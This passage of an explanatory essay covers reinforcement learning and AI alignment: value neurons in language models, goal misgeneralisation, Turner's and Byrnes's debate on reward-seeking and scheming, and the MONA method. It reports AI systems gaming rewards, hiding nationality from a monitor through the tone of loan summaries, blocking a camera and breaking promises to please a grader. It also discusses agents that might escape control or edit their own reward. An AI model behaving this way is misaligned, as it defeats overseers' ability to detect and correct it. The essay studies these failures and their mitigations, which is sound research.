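All of these rewards come from outside the agent being trained or from a calculation on its outputs. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value signal inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state, and Xu and colleagues call each number a neuron. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probe by TD learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

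Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's least important inputs. It predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons. Its predictions were modest before the model started its answer. A question the model would get right had about a 67% chance of scoring higher than one it would get wrong, compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for using the question's length alone. At the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

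To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model needs these neurons, researchers set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | Neurons from a next-word probe set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
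| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

In layer 2, the same change also cut accuracy on simpler mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%. It made little difference on two tests of factual recall, so the damage wasn't a general failure to produce text.

Other neurons tracked TD errors. Xu and colleagues divided the model's solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct results estimated the value at that point, and the change from one paragraph to the next gave the TD error. A second probe predicted these errors from a small set of "dopamine neurons". One of these neurons peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake.

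Predicted and actual TD errors were only weakly correlated on average. Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was at most 0.28, counting only paragraphs where the estimated value changed by more than 0.3. The signal was still useful for search. When the probe repeatedly picked the best of four possible next steps, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the steps were chosen at random.

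Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different solutions might pick out different neurons, and some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activations, so that setting them to zero disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to value. They also chose influential neurons in several other ways, and setting those to zero did less damage in the layer they compared, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, and they use "dopamine" only as an analogy for what the neurons predict.

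Even if the model represents value, that doesn't show that value reinforces its behaviour. A conditioned reinforcer makes the action before it more likely in future. When a language model solves a problem, its weights normally stay fixed, so a peak in a dopamine neuron doesn't change what the model does on the next problem. GRPO training does change the weights, but it calculates the advantage from the external reward, without using the activity of the value neurons.

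The value neurons also seem to form before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a model from before this training with two versions trained from it. The top 1% of value neurons overlapped far more across the models than random sets would, scoring about 0.28 against 0.005 (identical sets would score 1). Representing whether a solution is going well may help a model predict text, since correct and mistaken solutions tend to continue differently.

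Such a signal could still guide the model within one solution, for example by making it go back and check a step after the estimate falls. It would then be a signpost, in the sense of Shahan's account of food signals, and setting the neurons to zero could ruin the model's reasoning even if the signal reinforced nothing. Showing reinforcement would require a test more like Skinner's with the click. An experimenter could arrange for an arbitrary new action to activate the value neurons without improving the answer or earning any external reward, and then see whether the model came to choose that action more often.

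## What happens when the proxy and the goal come apart

Suppose the dog has learned the whole route to the biscuits, and then its owner stops buying them. The dog still walks to the cupboard and pulls the rope, but the shelf is empty. In the chaining model, each empty visit reduces the open cupboard's remaining learned value by a fixed fraction, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, 0.9ⁿ of the original value is left after *n* visits, or about 12% after 20.

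States earlier in the route lose their value later, because each state's value is updated only from the value of the state after it. If the dog completes the route *n* times without the biscuit, the fraction of its original value left in a state *k* actions from the missing biscuit equals the probability of getting fewer than *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten.

| Empty trips | Open cupboard | Closed cupboard | Hall |
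|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 68% |
| 40 | 1% | 8% | 22% |

After 20 trips the open cupboard has little value, but the hall still has two thirds of its value, so the dog is likely to set out again. Eligibility traces would shorten this delay, because one disappointment would lower the value of all three states at once.

### When nothing corrects the proxy

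Extinction happens only while an agent is still learning. If the learning rate is zero, the open cupboard keeps its full value no matter how many times the agent finds it empty. This applies to most neural networks in use, because developers usually fix the weights after training. A language-model agent may read in its transcript that the shelf is empty and try something else, but only if its policy already includes that response. It will also start the next task with the same weights.

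Further training doesn't always weaken the habit. If the agent pulls the rope and finds nothing in every attempt in a GRPO group, every advantage is zero and the habit stays as strong as before. An actor-critic would get negative TD errors from the same attempts until its value estimates fell.

An agent that is still learning may also avoid the experience that would correct it. Suppose the cupboard door once pinched the dog's paw, and the owner has since repaired it. If the dog stays away, it never learns that the door is safe. A value that is too high tends to get corrected, because the agent seeks out the reward and gets less than it expected, but a value that is too low can last as long as the agent keeps away. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking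 it would bring reward and raise the drug's learned value, but their present values keep them from trying it. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect.

When correction does work, it only makes the learned value match the primary reward, which may itself differ from what the designer wanted. If an agent exploits that difference, researchers call it reward hacking. They call it goal misgeneralisation if the reward was right in training but the agent, still competent in a new situation, pursues something else that coincided with the reward during training.

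### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known examples of goal misgeneralisation come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level with its own obstacles and enemies. The agent starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

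Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The trained agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had always led to the reward, so training had given them no reason to distinguish running right from getting the coin. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents made this mistake much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

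Colour, like location, can replace the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was the same whether the agent followed colour or shape, so its choice depended on which the network learned more easily.

The experiment closest to conditioned reinforcement used keys and chests. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. In training there were two chests for every key, so picking up a key nearly always helped. In the test there were two keys for every chest, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. An accurate value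 function would have given surplus keys no value, but the agent had learned a simpler rule that worked just as well in training.

The actor and critic in these agents had learned different proxies. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials. An agent's learned values may therefore not predict what it will do.

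### Values that outlast their training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when the rewarded goal changes. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then another, with three million training steps for each goal. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

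The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the others. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them.

The old value probably persisted because it was never extinguished. The training mazes in these experiments held only the current goal, so an agent that had learned to value diamonds and was now finding crosses never reached a diamond without a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new goal's other feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking in rats. Rescorla's work on associative learning inspired Brown and Young's small model, which predicts such preferences from an agent's training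 history.

These were small networks in simple mazes, but language models can show something similar. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that later reinforcement learning that conflicts with earlier training erodes some of a model's learned preferences, while others persist.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, which tested whether a language-model agent would be drawn to a useless key. The agent always succeeded when it needed the key to open a door on the way to its goal, but keys also influenced its behaviour in grids where they had no use and brought no reward. This resembles the keys-and-chests result but may have a different cause. Keys usually matter in stories and games, so a model could learn to go for them from text alone, without ever having been rewarded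 for getting one.

### Does reward become the aim?

If an agent rewarded for chests can pursue keys instead, it may not pursue reward either. Alex Turner argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his account, reward changes the agent by strengthening certain ways of acting in certain situations, and the agent need not value reward or even represent it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened collecting rubbish rather than pressing buttons. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

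Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward. If the goal was the only red object, selecting for reward also selected for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness. The behavior of CoinRun agents supports his argument, since they got high rewards in training without learning to seek the coin.

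An agent that has never tried a very rewarding drug has no experience from which to learn the drug's value. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy seem to count against Turner here. Value iteration, for example, would propagate the drug's value back through earlier states until even an agent on the other side of the world set off to get it. Turner answers that such proofs depend on far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

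The first commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but was sceptical of Turner's particular conclusions. The commenter pointed out that deep reinforcement learning typically searches for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner later narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world.

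He had already allowed for some exceptions. He expected intelligent agents to have weak, secondary desires for reward. He also thought that training on many different tasks might strengthen computations about reward, because reward may be the main thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

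### Plans that follow a learned value

Byrnes writes mainly about agents that do plan with a model of the world. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner quotes, he separates the reward function from the learned value function. Reward comes only after the agent has acted, so the agent must compare imagined plans by their learned value instead. Byrnes pictures the learning rule as a little demon that edits the agent's desires whenever they don't match the reward.

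Learning stops once the agent predicts the reward correctly, so whatever predicted it first tends to keep the credit. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". Suppose a child learns that sweets are rewarding and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child doesn't come to want the signals, because the sweets already predict the reward and there is no prediction error left to learn from. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents learned little about a new feature when a familiar one already predicted the reward.

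Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent usually won't aim at reward alone, but he is more pessimistic about what its learned values will become. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he considers reward functions that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects on the world. Such a function can punish only the lies it detects, so over many experiences it rewards "don't get caught lying" more consistently than "don't lie". Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn not to get caught and then to scheme, that is, to act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

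One objection Byrnes considers is that developers could set traps and punish the agent whenever it takes the bait. He replies that the agent would learn to recognise traps, just as a prisoner punished for failed escapes would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open. Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". But agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

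Byrnes admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't find every strategy that would increase reward. His main subject is a future kind of AI that learns and plans like a human brain. He extends the argument to language models if they come to get most of their competence from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

On this view, continued learning removes proxies that no longer lead to reward, but it also fits the agent's values more closely to any errors in the reward function. Stopping learning early limits the second effect but leaves some desires badly formed. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution to this tradeoff. Learning can also come too late. If an agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function, lowering the value of that plan won't undo it.

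### What would tell these positions apart

Turner and Byrnes both expect an agent to pursue learned proxies, so we can't use CoinRun to decide between their views. A more useful test would change what the agent knows about the reward while keeping the task the same. This would show whether the agent's behaviour depends on the reward or is a fixed habit, much as outcome devaluation does with animals.

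Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such a test on language models. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often models from two stages of OpenAI's o3 training broke the promise.

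| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's choice depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. In a separate set of coding tasks, the models also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

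These results count against the idea that reward will be at most a weak motive. They are less surprising given Turner's exceptions, because o3 was a pretrained language model that had practised many different tasks with graders. The tested versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the finished product. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early model break its promise less often.

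The experiment doesn't show why the models followed the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Testing Byrnes's prediction requires a different experiment, in which the model is confident that nobody will detect what it does. An agent that had learned only to avoid getting caught would then break the rule, while one like Turner's robot would go on collecting rubbish. This is hard to arrange because models sometimes recognise an artificial choice as a test and answer accordingly. Højmark and colleagues put the information in training documents instead of the prompt partly for this reason.

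### Keeping later rewards from flowing back

A chain can teach an agent to prepare for something its designer never wanted. Suppose the dog learns to close the kitchen door before raiding the cupboard, so that nobody stops it. Closing the door brings no food, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits that action for the biscuits that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed blocking this flow of credit with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

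With MONA, an agent chooses the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't enter the calculation. A trainer who foresees the biscuit can praise the dog for pulling the rope, but would see no point in closing the door and so wouldn't praise that. The dog can still learn a long sequence, provided that the trainer understands why each step helps.

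If the overseer's judgement equals the future reward expected under the best policy, the agent learns the best policy. A dog with the right shaping rewards could learn the whole route by the immediate-reward rule for the same reason. With MONA, however, the estimate of future reward comes from the overseer's foresight rather than what happened after the agent acted.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got the same rewards for each step, but it got no credit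 for writing easy tests that its code later passed. It scored lower than the ordinary model on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones.

In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance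 fell sharply but the MONA model's did not.

The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn this trick. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had already learned it.

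The overseer's approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used that model's success as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. A conditioned reinforcer learned by TD would have the same weakness, since its value also comes from results.

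### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that baffled experts during a match and later proved brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught an agent that move. Byrnes sets the method aside because he doubts it can produce a sufficiently capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

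MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or try to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA removes the incentive for longer schemes, but the agent might still carry one out by accident or because of something it learned before this training.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the task's perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad outcomes from examples. The table compares Heath's best result with the original project's figures.

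| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agent didn't cheat when trained with the learned overseer, but it usually failed to do anything useful. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the experiment can't show whether it failed because the overseer was poor or because the training was too short. The agent also learned too little to be a good test of whether the overseer prevents cheating.

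### What the shaping guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from earning extra reward by circling through learned proxies. It guarantees that adding the proxies doesn't change which policy is best for the stated reward. The proxies can still affect what the agent aims for, because that also depends on which policy training finds and what that policy does in new situations.

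In the original CoinRun levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward, so a perfectly trained agent could be doing either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves in general that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Shaping can't remove the ambiguity, because it changes the return of both policies by the same amount.

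The ambiguity can remain even if some training levels separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose average return is within a small distance ε of the best possible, where returns run from 0 to 1. If the fraction of training levels that separate the goals is at most ε, such an agent can pursue the proxy in every level. For example, if the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 on average. In a new setting where 90% of levels separate the goals, and pursuing the proxy in such a level can lower the return by at least 0.5, the same agent could lose more than 0.45 on average.

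Shaping does not change this set of nearly optimal policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training could produce the wrong policy, but they do not show how likely that is. In CoinRun, separating the goals in just 2% of levels helped a great deal.

Shaping can still affect which of the nearly optimal policies an agent learns. If the potential in CoinRun is minus the distance to the end of the level, the agent gets a useful signal every time it moves right, long before it reaches the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. This potential might therefore make running right even easier to learn, although their experiments didn't test shaping. A potential based on distance to the coin would give a different signal only in levels where the coin isn't at the end.

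Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead change the training levels. A second program looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. Regret is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return in a level. If a simulated mouse always heads for the corner where it usually finds cheese, the program can move the cheese. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will come within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than standard training, but didn't always find a policy with such low regret.

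The method needs a simulator that can produce situations where the proxy and the goal differ, and a reward that is correct in those situations. It would help with a mouse that prefers corners to cheese, but not with an agent that lies when its reward function can't detect the lie. That agent loses no reward by lying, so its measured regret is zero and the search doesn't select the situation.
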